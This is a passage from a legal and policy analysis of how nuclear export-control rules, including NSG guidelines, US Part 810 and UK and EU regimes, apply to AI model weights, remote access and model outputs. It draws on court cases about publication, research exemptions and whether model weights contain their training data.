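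The proposal would change the definition, not just clarify it. Under the present wording, a project to develop one listed component has a specific practical aim from the start, so even an early concept at readiness level 2 could be controlled. Stewart's scheme would exempt it until the work was more mature. A readiness level also has to relate to some application, and researchers may not know every listed item their work could contribute to. The European Commission included an appendix on readiness levels in its 2021 guidance for researchers.

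The American exemption in Part 810 covers "fundamental research", which includes both basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university project to improve a reactor component could therefore be exempt in the United States because its results are open, but not in Europe, because its aim is practical. The Export Administration Regulations also require that the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

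#### Training a general model

A company that trains a general model to sell access to it has a practical aim, so the training is not basic scientific research under the NSG's definition. The model's wide range of possible uses does little to change this, even though the definition refers to a "specific" aim, because making a commercial product is still an aim other than learning about fundamental principles.

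By contrast, a university group that trains a small model to find out how neural networks store facts could be doing basic research. But the exemption would not lift controls on information that the group put into the model. If the group used a confidential reactor manual as a test document, the manual would remain controlled technology, and so would a copy that the model could reproduce. Otherwise, anyone could remove the controls on a document by running an experiment on it.

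#### Publishing a paper with weights

A paper and the model weights published with it may fall under different exemptions. The paper's findings about how the model learns may be basic research. The weights are a working tool, so under the NSG's rules the public-domain exemption is the safer basis for exempting them, once they are publicly available. In the United States, the weights may also count as a result of fundamental research if the research group ordinarily publishes such work.

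The British and American exemptions treat unpublished work differently. If unreleased weights contain controlled technology and the project has a practical aim, a British team could need a licence to send them to a reviewer in Canada, even if the reviewer is a scientist. An American team could rely on its intention to publish, but a company that shares weights with a few research partners and plans to keep them closed could not.

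#### Answering a physics question

If a student asks a model why some atomic nuclei split more easily than others, the answer is not controlled, because it is not specific information required for a listed item and because it is in many textbooks. The basic research exemption is a weaker explanation, because basic research is defined as work to acquire *new* knowledge and the student is learning something already known.

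The basic research exemption becomes relevant when a physicist uses a model to work on an unsolved problem. If the aim is to understand how a material responds to radiation, the model's calculations are part of basic research, and the definition doesn't require a person to do every step. If the physicist then asks which material would best suit a particular reactor component, the work has a specific practical aim and the exemption no longer applies, even though the conversation, the user and much of the physics are the same.

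The developer often cannot tell a user's purpose, because a reactor designer and a theorist may ask the same question about neutrons. The exemption describes the purpose of the work, so the user's purpose seems to matter more than the developer's. But it is the developer who might need an export licence, so relying on a guess about the user's purpose would be risky. The content of the answer, and whether it is already public, are easier to check.

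### Published weights outside, private weights inside

Strangely, these rules can restrict sharing a model privately more than publishing it. Suppose two companies have identical weights that contain some controlled technology. The one that posts them publicly may need no licence on the American reading, but the one that sends them to a single trusted laboratory in an allied country, under a strict confidentiality agreement, does need one.

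Publishing a model's weights gives a company less of an advantage under the public-domain exemption than it might appear. Most of what a general model contains is not listed technology, so publication removes little or nothing from control. A company that keeps its weights in its own country and shares them with no foreigner has made no transfer, so it needs no licence either. On the stricter British and European reading, a company that publishes its weights would have needed a licence for the first release.

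Those who consider the result a flaw can point to the purpose of the controls, which the UK government describes as preventing essential information from becoming available to proliferators. A public release makes information available to all of them and cannot be undone. A licensing officer who would refuse to let one laboratory have a file has no say over a public release that makes it available to that laboratory and millions of others.

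The exemption also relies on companies' commercial interest in secrecy, which protects AI model weights less reliably than blueprints. The British guide says that exporters are unlikely, for commercial reasons, to put controlled technology on freely available sites. Manufacturers do guard their designs, so governments could rely on self-interest for much of the protection. But AI companies have given away weights that cost a great deal to train, because wide use brings them customers, outside improvements and influence.

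Stewart concluded from the case studies that written information alone does not enable anyone to make an item of concern, because people also need practical know-how that usually passes from person to person. This makes it fairly safe to exempt books, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a model that can answer follow-up questions and help a user find mistakes, to the extent that the model can replace an experienced colleague.

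One reason to think the result is intended is that it is very difficult to stop information from spreading once it is public, which Stewart saw as a strong rationale for the exemption. A licence requirement for public information would burden honest exporters without stopping a weapons programme from downloading the file. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group accept this reasoning for goods too. According to Reitmann's brief on the group, its technical experts discuss removing controls from items that have become too widely available to control. The United States likewise exempted published weights from a short-lived rule on advanced models.

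Another reason for the exemption is freedom to publish, since without it a customs authority could decide which books scientists may sell abroad. The exemption is as old as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) first controls on technology. The British government states that the controls should not interfere unduly with normal commercial or academic practices. On this view, export law is meant to regulate private transfers, and governments should use secrecy law for the small amount of information that nobody may publish. The NSG also asks suppliers to protect facility information from terrorists "in addition to" controlling its transfer, which suggests that its members never expected export licences to protect sensitive information on their own.

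The argument that controls are futile is convincing for information that is already public. It does not justify exempting the first release, because a licence requirement could still keep the information from spreading until the developer uploads the weights. Only the argument for free publication applies to the first release, and it is stronger for a physics paper than for a company's confidential plant procedures. The exemption for later sharing therefore looks deliberate and sensible, while the freedom to make a first release looks more like a gap that some governments have closed and others have chosen to leave open.

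Closing the gap for AI models would be awkward. Stewart proposed a penalty for deliberate evasion, which could apply to a developer that released Model C to avoid a licence. It would probably not apply to Model A's developer, who does not know which controlled passages the weights contain, unless a court decided that failing to check the training data was negligent. Stewart also suggested withholding the public-domain exemption from information on mature weapons technologies. If a published model contained such information, every university or website that held a copy could then need a licence to share it.

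## Transfers by download, remote access and conversation

A developer needs an export licence only if it transfers something to a foreign recipient, however sensitive its model is. Sending a crate or a disk abroad is clearly a transfer, but when a model in one country answers a question from another, officials first have to decide what has been transferred. The NSG guidelines leave most of that decision to national law.

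At the Cape Town plenary in July 2025, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed a good-practice paper on intangible transfers. According to the group's *Good Practices* page, the paper gives practical measures for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology, but that description mentions neither cloud services nor AI. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which the South African foreign ministry published after the meeting, mentions neither AI nor intangible transfers. The group lists the intangible transfers paper beside four others, on subjects such as company compliance and brokering. All five are advice, so they would not bind a licensing officer.

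### Acts that count as a transfer

National rules are more specific, and they differ most on storage and on transfers to foreign nationals within the country. The two American sets of rules, the Export Administration Regulations and Part 810, also differ from each other.

| Act | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to someone abroad | Export | Transfer to the country where the recipient is | Export |
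| Upload to a server abroad | Export if people outside the EU can reach the content; storage alone is less clear | No transfer if only people in the UK open it | Export, with an exception for some encrypted dual-use technology |
| Access from abroad to a file at home | Export | Transfer to the country where the reader is | Export of whatever technology the reader sees |
| Encrypted storage | No settled rule | Encryption does not remove the need for a licence | Exempt under conditions for dual-use technology; no such exemption in Part 810 |
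| Advice by telephone or video | Export if it describes controlled technology | Transfer if the speaker reads out a document or describes it closely | Export, and "assistance" under Part 810 |
| Disclosure to a foreign national at home | Normally no export | No licence, unless for weapons of mass destruction abroad | Export, unless the person has permanent residence or protected status |

British rules depend on where people are, not on where the servers are or what route the data takes. A British company can keep controlled drawings on a server in Ireland without a licence if only staff in Britain open them. If an employee opens the drawings in a hotel in Delhi, the company has transferred them to India, even if the employee shows them to nobody. An Indian engineer can read the same drawings in the company's Manchester office without a licence, provided the work is not for a weapon of mass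 destruction.

In the United States, the company would normally have to consider the engineer's nationality too. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". To identify the home country, the Commerce Department uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the Energy Department considers every citizenship and permanent residence, according to its *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. The Energy Department tells employers to seek advice about someone who is, for example, a citizen of both France and Iran.

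The EU's dual-use regulation covers sending technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, including describing it over the telephone, and making it available to people there. The Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005) records what a working party had agreed under an earlier regulation. Twenty years later, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, was still asking for clearer guidance. Its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) suggests that encrypted technology should not count as an export, even if someone abroad downloads it, as long as nobody there can decipher it. The World Nuclear Association similarly complains that the rules were designed for paper, while plant owners now assemble all the information about a facility in one digital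 model and store it in the cloud.

An exemption for encrypted data would help an AI developer less than an engineering firm. It would cover an encrypted backup of the weights kept abroad, but not a model in use, because a server has to decrypt the weights to answer a question and the customer has to be able to read the answer.

The British rule on spoken advice is narrower than the NSG's definition of technology, which includes instruction and working knowledge. The UK government requires a licence for a telephone call if the technology is in a document and the caller reads it out, or describes it well enough to achieve much the same result. An expert who speaks from memory may fall outside that rule, but is still covered by the stricter one on weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot's written answer is plainly a document. If a voice assistant generates its answer directly as sound, a developer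 could argue that no document exists, but an official would have little reason to treat spoken and written versions of the same answer differently.

The British guidance requires a licence before anyone uploads controlled technology to a site where a group of people overseas will have access to it as soon as it is saved. A developer would therefore need a licence before posting an open-weight model if the weights contained such technology and the developer could not rely on the public-domain exemption. The guidance makes the owner of the technology responsible, not the company that stores it, so the duty to get the licence would fall on the developer.

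### The scope of Part 810

The American nuclear rules are especially relevant because many leading AI companies are American and because Part 810 regulates help as well as documents. It applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who "directly or indirectly" takes part in developing or producing special nuclear material abroad. Power reactors produce plutonium as they run, so this wording covers the ordinary nuclear industry. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation lists the activities: uranium and plutonium conversion, fuel fabrication, enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, and the development, production or use of the main parts of a reactor. The rules exclude uranium mining and mostly exclude fusion reactors. The US Department of Energy also excludes a nuclear plant's diesel generators and switchyard.

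"Technology" under Part 810 means assistance or technical data required for one of these activities. The rule lists the same examples of "assistance" as the NSG's text, from instruction to consulting services, but adds "any other assistance as determined by the Secretary". The Secretary of Energy could apparently use those words to bring AI services under the rule without the NSG's agreement. "Technical data" is also broader than in the NSG's text, and includes algorithms and computer codes even if they affect the production of special nuclear material only indirectly. A model built to design reactor fuel easily fits that description, but a general model is a doubtful fit because the information must still be required for a covered activity.

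An activity covered by Part 810 needs either a general authorization, which the Secretary has granted in advance to everyone who meets its terms, or a specific authorization, which the exporter has to apply for. The subject and the destination determine which one is needed.

| Technology or assistance | To a country on the approved list | To any other country |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power reactors and their fuel | General | Specific |
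| Operational safety at an existing civilian reactor under safeguards | General | General, after notice and written approval |
| Reactor technology for a foreign employee at a licensed US plant | General | General, under extra conditions |
| Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water, plutonium fuel, production reactors | Specific | Specific |
| Anything the exporter knows, or has reason to know, is meant to help make a nuclear explosive device | None available | None available |

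The approved list, in the eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810*, includes Japan, France, Canada and Kazakhstan, but not China or India. The list changes from time to time. Mexico was on it by September 2025, although the department's answers to common questions still treat Mexico as unlisted. An exporter using a general authorization must report the activity afterwards. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* adds a few narrow categories, such as work for the IAEA and help in a radiological emergency. Neither general nor specific authorizations permit the transfer of classified information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on general and specific authorization* (2024).

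Two of the US Department of Energy's answers are particularly relevant to AI. One concerns a company that wants to give seminars to a foreign customer, based on documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public databases. The documents are outside Part 810, but the department warns that an interpretation or analysis of public information may be subject to the rules if it is not itself public. No other official text comes closer to a rule on assembled information. The answer suggests that the developer of Model D, the model of published nuclear documents, might need authorization when the model compares or corrects its sources for a foreign customer. However, the answer is not a binding interpretation, and the word "may" allows the department to ignore trivial analysis.

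The other answer concerns a company that advises a foreign firm on best operating practices while the firm builds new reactors. The department says this advice needs a specific authorization if the country is unlisted, unless the adviser supplies only public information. The safety route does not apply because it covers only existing reactors. Nothing in the definition of assistance would obviously change the result if an AI developer's customer asked for the same advice through a chat window.

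### What leaves the country when a model answers

Suppose an American company runs Model B, the general closed model, on servers in the United States, and a user in India asks it for help with a reactor component. The answer is an export if it contains controlled technology that is not public, even though the weights stay in the United States.

Whether access to the model is itself an export is much less certain. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that American export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use software over the internet. This is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to such use. The British guidance on remote access does not cover this use either, since it concerns people abroad who open stored technology, and Model B's user cannot open the weights.

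These doubts about remote access come from the Commerce Department's rules, and they matter less under Part 810. The Energy Department does not have to show that a file crossed the border, or that using software counts as receiving it, because providing assistance is enough for Part 810 to apply. A developer could reply that it provides a general tool and not assistance with reactors, but this becomes less convincing the longer a conversation about one reactor goes on.

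If the Indian user uploads a plant's drawings to the server, that may also be an export from India under Indian law. Under the British rules, when someone abroad uploads controlled technology to a server in the UK, sending it back is not a licensable transfer from the UK. By the same logic, a model in Britain could return the user's own drawings without a licence, but its new advice about them would have to be assessed separately. If the model marks its changes directly on the drawings, the same file will contain both the original drawings and the new advice.

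The moment of export is harder to determine for a model than for a shared folder. Under British guidance, a company that grants individual permissions should get the licence before giving an overseas user access to controlled files. But a model's answers do not exist until a user asks for them, and most users will never ask for anything controlled. It makes sense to treat each answer from Model B as a separate possible export. For Model C, the closed model trained on unpublished plant data, a developer would be wiser to settle the licensing question when it opens the account, because the customer is paying for controlled answers.

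Moving the servers abroad would do little to avoid the controls. The British rules depend on the location of the person who makes the technology available, and Part 810 applies to people under US jurisdiction wherever they act. Part 810 also makes those people responsible for foreign subsidiaries to the extent that they control them.

### Who exports the answer

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest argument that AI companies are already exporters. It concerns the American rules on arms and dual-use goods, not Part 810, but Part 810 defines technology by its content in much the same way. The article concludes that a model's answer can be controlled technology, because a schematic contains the same information whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter, which leaves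 the company that built the model, runs it and gave the user an account as the exporter.

The article relies on the Export Administration Regulations' definition of an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. Under this definition, the exporter would be the developer, who decides who may have an account, what the model refuses and whether to offer the service in India. A developer might object that the user determined the content by asking for it, but a consultant's clients also choose the questions, and the consultant still sends the advice.

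By contrast, a company that only rents out the servers is more like a telephone company that carries a call. The British rule on owners and hosts supports that distinction. Responsibility is harder to assign when a business builds its own product on a developer's model and sells it abroad. Just Security's conclusion doesn't cover this case, because it is limited to cases where one company both develops and deploys the model. The business chooses the customers and often supplies the documents, so it looks more like the exporter, though the developer still controls the model and could cut off the business's access. Part 810 could apply to both the business and the developer, since it covers people who take part "indirectly".

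The user can also become an exporter. For example, someone in Texas may receive an answer that contains controlled technology and email it to a colleague in India. That is an export by the user, whether or not the developer is also an exporter.

According to Just Security, civil liability under the American rules it discusses is strict, so a company can be liable without knowing what it exported. The company would not automatically have a defence if a user tricked its model into answering. Under British guidance, exporters should likewise find out, before a call or an email, what technology it contains and where the recipient is. Part 810's general authorization requirement has no knowledge test either, although the separate bar on helping with explosive devices does. Criminal punishment under the Atomic Energy Act, however, requires a wilful violation.

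CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that American people and companies are prohibited from supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction, even when every item involved is outside US export controls. A company that knew it was helping a user develop such a weapon could therefore be in breach even if none of its model's answers was controlled technology.

#### Rules for deliberate exporters

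The usual reply is that these rules assume an exporter who chooses what to send and to whom. An article in Just Security accepts much of this argument. Classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A developer cannot do this for every answer. It could block whole technical subjects, but that would make the model far less useful to the many people who ask for ordinary reasons. If it does neither, it risks breaking the law. The article proposes that the government set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers.

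In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models by any foreign national, at home or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the order, noting that people register with an email address, that anyone can disguise their location with commercial software, and that an American could pass the models' answers on. It concludes that the rule on foreigners inside the country made compliance impossible.

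The objection is strong against controls on all access but weaker against controls on particular answers. An order that depends on users' nationality requires a company to know something about every user, including the millions who never ask about anything sensitive. A developer that filters a narrow set of nuclear subjects for everyone doesn't need to know who is asking. The possibility that users will forward answers is also a weak objection, since people can forward manuals too, and export law has always handled this by making the sender responsible.

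A company that finds a rule hard to follow is still subject to it until the government changes the rule or declines to enforce it. However, the government may rarely learn of violations. Brockmann, a researcher at the Swedish institute SIPRI, notes that authorities see very little of intangible transfers and depend on audits and digital forensics to prove violations. Brockmann adds that some AI companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. A closed model's logs may be better evidence than a telephone call leaves, but the company holds them and the government has to know to ask for them.

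### A foreign engineer questions Model C

Suppose an American reactor-services company trains Model C on its unpublished procedures for maintaining primary coolant pumps. An engineer at an Indian utility describes a vibrating pump to the model, sends it measurements and receives a repair procedure.

The pump is a reactor part covered by Part 810, and the procedure is neither public nor general engineering, so the procedure is technical data and the exchange as a whole is assistance. The services company is the exporter, even if it rents its servers from someone else. India is not on the approved list, so the company would ordinarily need a specific authorization before opening the account. If the engineer had asked about the plant's switchyard instead, Part 810 would not apply.

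The company may have a quicker route if the pump belongs to an existing civilian reactor under IAEA safeguards and the repair concerns operational safety. It can then notify the Energy Department and wait for written approval, which normally takes up to 45 days. If the utility is still building the reactor, the same answer from the model requires the full application. The model cannot reliably distinguish the two cases, so the company would have to name the eligible reactors in the contract and limit the account to them.

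The general authorization would cover giving the repair procedure to an engineer at a Japanese utility, and the company would only have to report the transfer, but it would not cover enrichment. If the training data included an enrichment plant's files, the company would need a specific authorization before the model could output information derived from them to a customer in any country, including Japan. The simplest precaution is to train a separate model without those files.

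If the Indian engineer moves to the United States and an American employer hires the engineer for a licensed nuclear plant, a general authorization can cover access to Model C there. The plant must have granted the engineer unescorted access under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the engineer must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the employer must report. If the engineer instead joins the services company's own software team, in an office that is not a licensed facility, the general authorization does not apply and the company needs a specific one. Once the engineer becomes a permanent resident, the company no longer needs authorization to give the engineer access.

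The company can manage all this because it has few customers and knows their names. It can check passports when it opens an account, restrict each account to certain subjects and keep the conversations for its reports. Just Security recommends similar controls for foreign staff at AI laboratories, through the technology control plans that universities and defence firms already use. The application is harder, because it has to describe technology that the model has not yet produced. The company would probably have to describe it by subject, such as maintenance of a given pump, and then test whether the model stays within that subject.

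A British company with the same model would have to keep track of where people were when they used it. It would need a licence for the engineer in India but not for the same engineer in Manchester, whatever passport the engineer held. When its British staff travelled abroad, it would have to switch off their access or get a licence for each country they worked from.

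## What courts have decided about publication, research and model weights

No published judgment appears to have applied nuclear export rules to an AI model. Courts have ruled on some of the questions such a case would raise, including whether sending a paper to a journal is an export, whether an article drawn from public sources can be secret, and whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. Most of these rulings come from other fields, such as influenza research and copyright, and several were never tested on appeal.

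### The influenza paper

A dispute about bird flu research is the best guide to how a European court might read the public-domain and basic-research exemptions. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that a team there had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The team prepared a paper for *Science*, an American journal. The EU's control list included the virus and related technology, and it uses the same definitions of both exemptions for viruses and reactors.

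The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the manuscript outside the EU required an export licence. No European government had previously required one for a paper going to an international journal, according to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*. Exporting without a licence carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012, received the licence three days later, and published in June. The medical centre then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence.

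Charatsis recounts in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that Fouchier's side relied on both exemptions. They argued that the project was basic research because it aimed to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission, and that its methods were in the public domain because scientists had been publishing ways to modify influenza viruses since 2000. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives even if the overall aim was fundamental, and that known methods can produce new results.

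The District Court in Haarlem sided with the government in September 2013. It held that the exemptions should be read narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court found that making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. It also found that the public domain exemption did not apply, because the team's steps and choices had led to new outcomes. The court took the journal's willingness to publish as a sign that the findings were new.

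On this reasoning, the developer of Model D, which was trained only on published nuclear documents, could not rely on those documents being public if the model selected material from them and combined it into something new. A physicist who uses a model for a series of practical steps towards a theoretical result would also have trouble claiming the research exemption.

The court's point about the journal may have wider implications than the court intended. Good journals publish almost exclusively new work, so a manuscript with controlled content would almost never be in the public domain before its first publication. That supports the stricter reading of the exemption, under which the first release of a model's weights needs a licence but later sharing does not.

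However, the Haarlem ruling no longer has legal force. The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled it in mid-2015 without deciding whether either exemption applied. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so he had nothing to gain from the case and the lower court should not have heard it. In Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said the common opinion was still that scientists had to ask for a licence. Anyone who objected would have to go to court before applying. In his slides *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), he noted a "continuing lack of clarity about the legal basis" for the policy.

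An AI developer who wanted to test the rule in court would face the same difficulty. Once the government grants a licence, the developer may have no case to bring, and publishing without a licence risks prosecution.

The dispute also leaves open how the rules apply to a public upload. The licence covered a manuscript going to a journal in the United States, and the authorities treated the author as the exporter because an author can withdraw a paper before it appears. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal would not formally require a licence, although foreigners could read the article online within minutes, and did not recall either court discussing this. Posting an open-weight model involves an online release but no foreign editor, so a court would first have to decide whether the release alone requires a licence.

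The Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), a letter to parliament, describes the export licence as the only legal way the government could have prevented publication, and one that applied only at the end of the research. Enemark objected that officials could only refuse the licence or let everyone read the paper, and proposed a permit for sending sensitive findings to a list of named recipients. For AI models, the equivalent would be a licence to share weights with particular laboratories, though a recipient can pass on a file as easily as a manuscript.

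### Weapon information that is secret from the start

American law has a separate regime for the most sensitive nuclear information, and it applies whether or not the information is exported. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of such material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret automatically, whereas most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The government released most information about ordinary power reactors long ago, so the rule matters mainly for weapons and some ways of producing nuclear material.

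The definition of Restricted Data does not mention who produced the data, so the government argues that it includes ideas that private people work out without seeing a secret document. It is an offence to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

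In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government replied that much of the information in the article had never been published, and that even information from the public domain could become secret when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

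In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to publish the disputed technical parts of an article by Morland. Warren found that the article contained concepts not available to the public. He added that assembling even the public information had taken skill, because Morland had needed to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses. Warren compared this to how the physicist G. I. Taylor worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in a magazine.

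Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He worried that it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding dead ends.

A capable AI model could give a user the same kind of help with a large public literature. Restricted Data law covers complete weapons, which neither NSG list does, and unlike the guidelines, it has no general exemption for published information. It can apply to an answer given to a user in Ohio as well as one in India, if the developer has the required reason to believe the information will cause harm or benefit a foreign nation.

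The ruling is a weaker precedent than its language suggests. Because Warren found that some of the concepts were not public, the case did not depend on whether a collection of only public facts can be secret. The order also concerned one finished article, which the judge could read and the government could mark up. Nobody can read model weights like an article, and the developer of a general model may have no reason to believe that it contains Restricted Data until a test or a government warning indicates that it does.

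No higher court reviewed the reasoning, so it is still unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to treat privately derived information as secret. The order kept the article out of print for about eight months, but it became pointless when other newspapers printed the supposed secret while the case was in progress, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. An order against an open-weight model would become pointless much sooner if it came after the first downloads.

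### Gun designs on the internet

The American dispute over gun files is closer to an open-weight release, because it concerned digital files that do something when loaded into a machine. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department, which administered the controls on arms exports, told the group to take the files down while it determined whether they were controlled technical data. It considered putting such data on a website open to foreigners an export. The group sued in 2015, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it.

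In 2016 the federal appeals court for Texas voted two to one against suspending the requirement while the lawsuit continued. The majority held that the public interest in national security outweighed the temporary harm to the group, partly because the files would stay online permanently even if the government later won. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The dissenting judge thought the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

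In 2018 the government settled the case by agreeing to let the group publish its files. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle set that decision aside because officials had not followed the required procedure. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's rules, which do not normally control published information. Another appeals court let that move take effect in 2021, after concluding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it.

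Six years of litigation produced no appellate ruling on whether the government may require a licence for posting such files, but it did lead to a new regulation. When the Commerce Department took over regulating these files, it narrowed its exemption for published information. A file posted online is still controlled if it is ready for a machine to use in making a complete firearm or its frame or receiver. Books and articles about gunsmithing are unaffected.

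That exception is probably the most useful part of the episode for thinking about AI models. Officials rewrote the exemption for one kind of file, chosen for what it does when someone runs it, rather than arguing that a file on a public website was unpublished. A government could draft a similar exception for weights, and it would work reasonably well for a model built to design one listed component. It would be much harder to write for Model A, the general open-weight model, because a general model has no single recognisable product as a gun file does.

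A developer would probably challenge such a rule on free speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits model weights poorly, since nobody reads them to learn what someone else thinks. The developer might do better to argue that restricting the weights restricts the text people use the model to produce. American courts have not settled whether either argument works for AI models.

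### Paid advice to a Chinese reactor company

Restricting private technical help raises fewer constitutional difficulties than restricting publication, and the United States has imprisoned an American nuclear engineer, Allen Ho, for providing such help. Ho, who ran a consulting firm called Energy Technology International, recruited American specialists to advise China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-owned reactor operator, on civilian projects that included fuel and reactor computer codes. Neither Ho nor the specialists had the Energy Department's authorisation.

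A federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted Ho, the firm and the Chinese company on a charge of conspiring to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. Part 810 regulates this activity, which includes help with ordinary power reactors. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 and received 24 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine, according to the department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*.

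Arranging for experts to advise a foreign company was enough for the offence, even without a shipment of equipment, a classified document or a weapons programme. One specialist, Tennessee Valley Authority manager Ching Guey, had also pleaded guilty, in 2015, and cooperated with investigators. King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* notes that the government relied on a part of the nuclear export rules that it had not used before, and concludes that the government intends to enforce the rules even for countries with a mature nuclear industry.

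Suppose the developer of Model C, which is trained on unpublished plant data, sold the same Chinese company an account without authorisation, and the model answered the questions that Ho's specialists had answered. Prosecutors would have a similar case, because there would be a contract, a known customer and a known purpose, and the developer could hardly say it had not meant to help.

Such a case would be hard to build against the developer of Model B, the general closed model, if a Chinese reactor engineer were one of millions of subscribers. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Ho knew the client and the work, but the developer might not know about the engineer. The case would be easier to build if the Energy Department wrote to the developer about a particular account and the developer left it open.

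Because Ho pleaded guilty, no judge had to rule on a disputed meaning of "assistance". The case does not settle whether a machine's answers count as assistance, or how general advice must be to fall outside the rules.

### Whether weights contain what a model was trained on

Under the NSG's definition, technical data can be "written or recorded on other media or devices". If a developer trains a model on a controlled manual, a court might therefore have to decide whether the weights are a recording of the manual. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on a similar copyright question in November 2025.

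| | *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich | *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs from an image library |
| Model | Two ChatGPT language models | Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures |
| Legal question | Is a memorised lyric in the weights a reproduction? | Are the weights an "infringing copy"? |
| Evidence | The models gave the lyrics back without any trick | No copies of the photographs in the weights |
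| Holding | Yes | No |
| Status | Not final when issued | Getty has permission to appeal |

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in OpenAI's models, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates the ruling, and that it did not need to know in detail how memorisation works. Hogan Lovells explain that the finding did not depend on whether the models hold the lyrics as probability values or as a plain copy. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

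Before the judgment, Getty dropped its main claim, about training, because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It was left arguing that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy in the form of the model itself. The judge accepted that an intangible model can be an "article" in copyright law, but found that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). The weights held no copy of any photograph, so they could not be an infringing copy.

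The Munich and London rulings differ in approach, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes them as directly contradictory, but much of the difference comes from the facts. The Munich court had lyrics that the models produced when prompted, while the London court had no comparable proof that particular photographs were in the weights. A judge could accept both decisions by holding that weights contain a work only when the model can reproduce it.

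The law may still change in both countries. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify related questions. In London, Getty received permission in December 2025 to argue on appeal that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. The judge who granted permission thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending.

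#### What carries over to technical data

The Munich court's reasoning about storage applies fairly well to export control, because an export official also needs to know whether a particular text can be recovered from the file. If Model C reliably reproduces a confidential maintenance procedure, it would be strange to say that the procedure is recorded in the weights under copyright law but not under export control. On that view, sending Model C's weights to a data centre abroad would transfer the procedure even if nobody there prompted the model for it.

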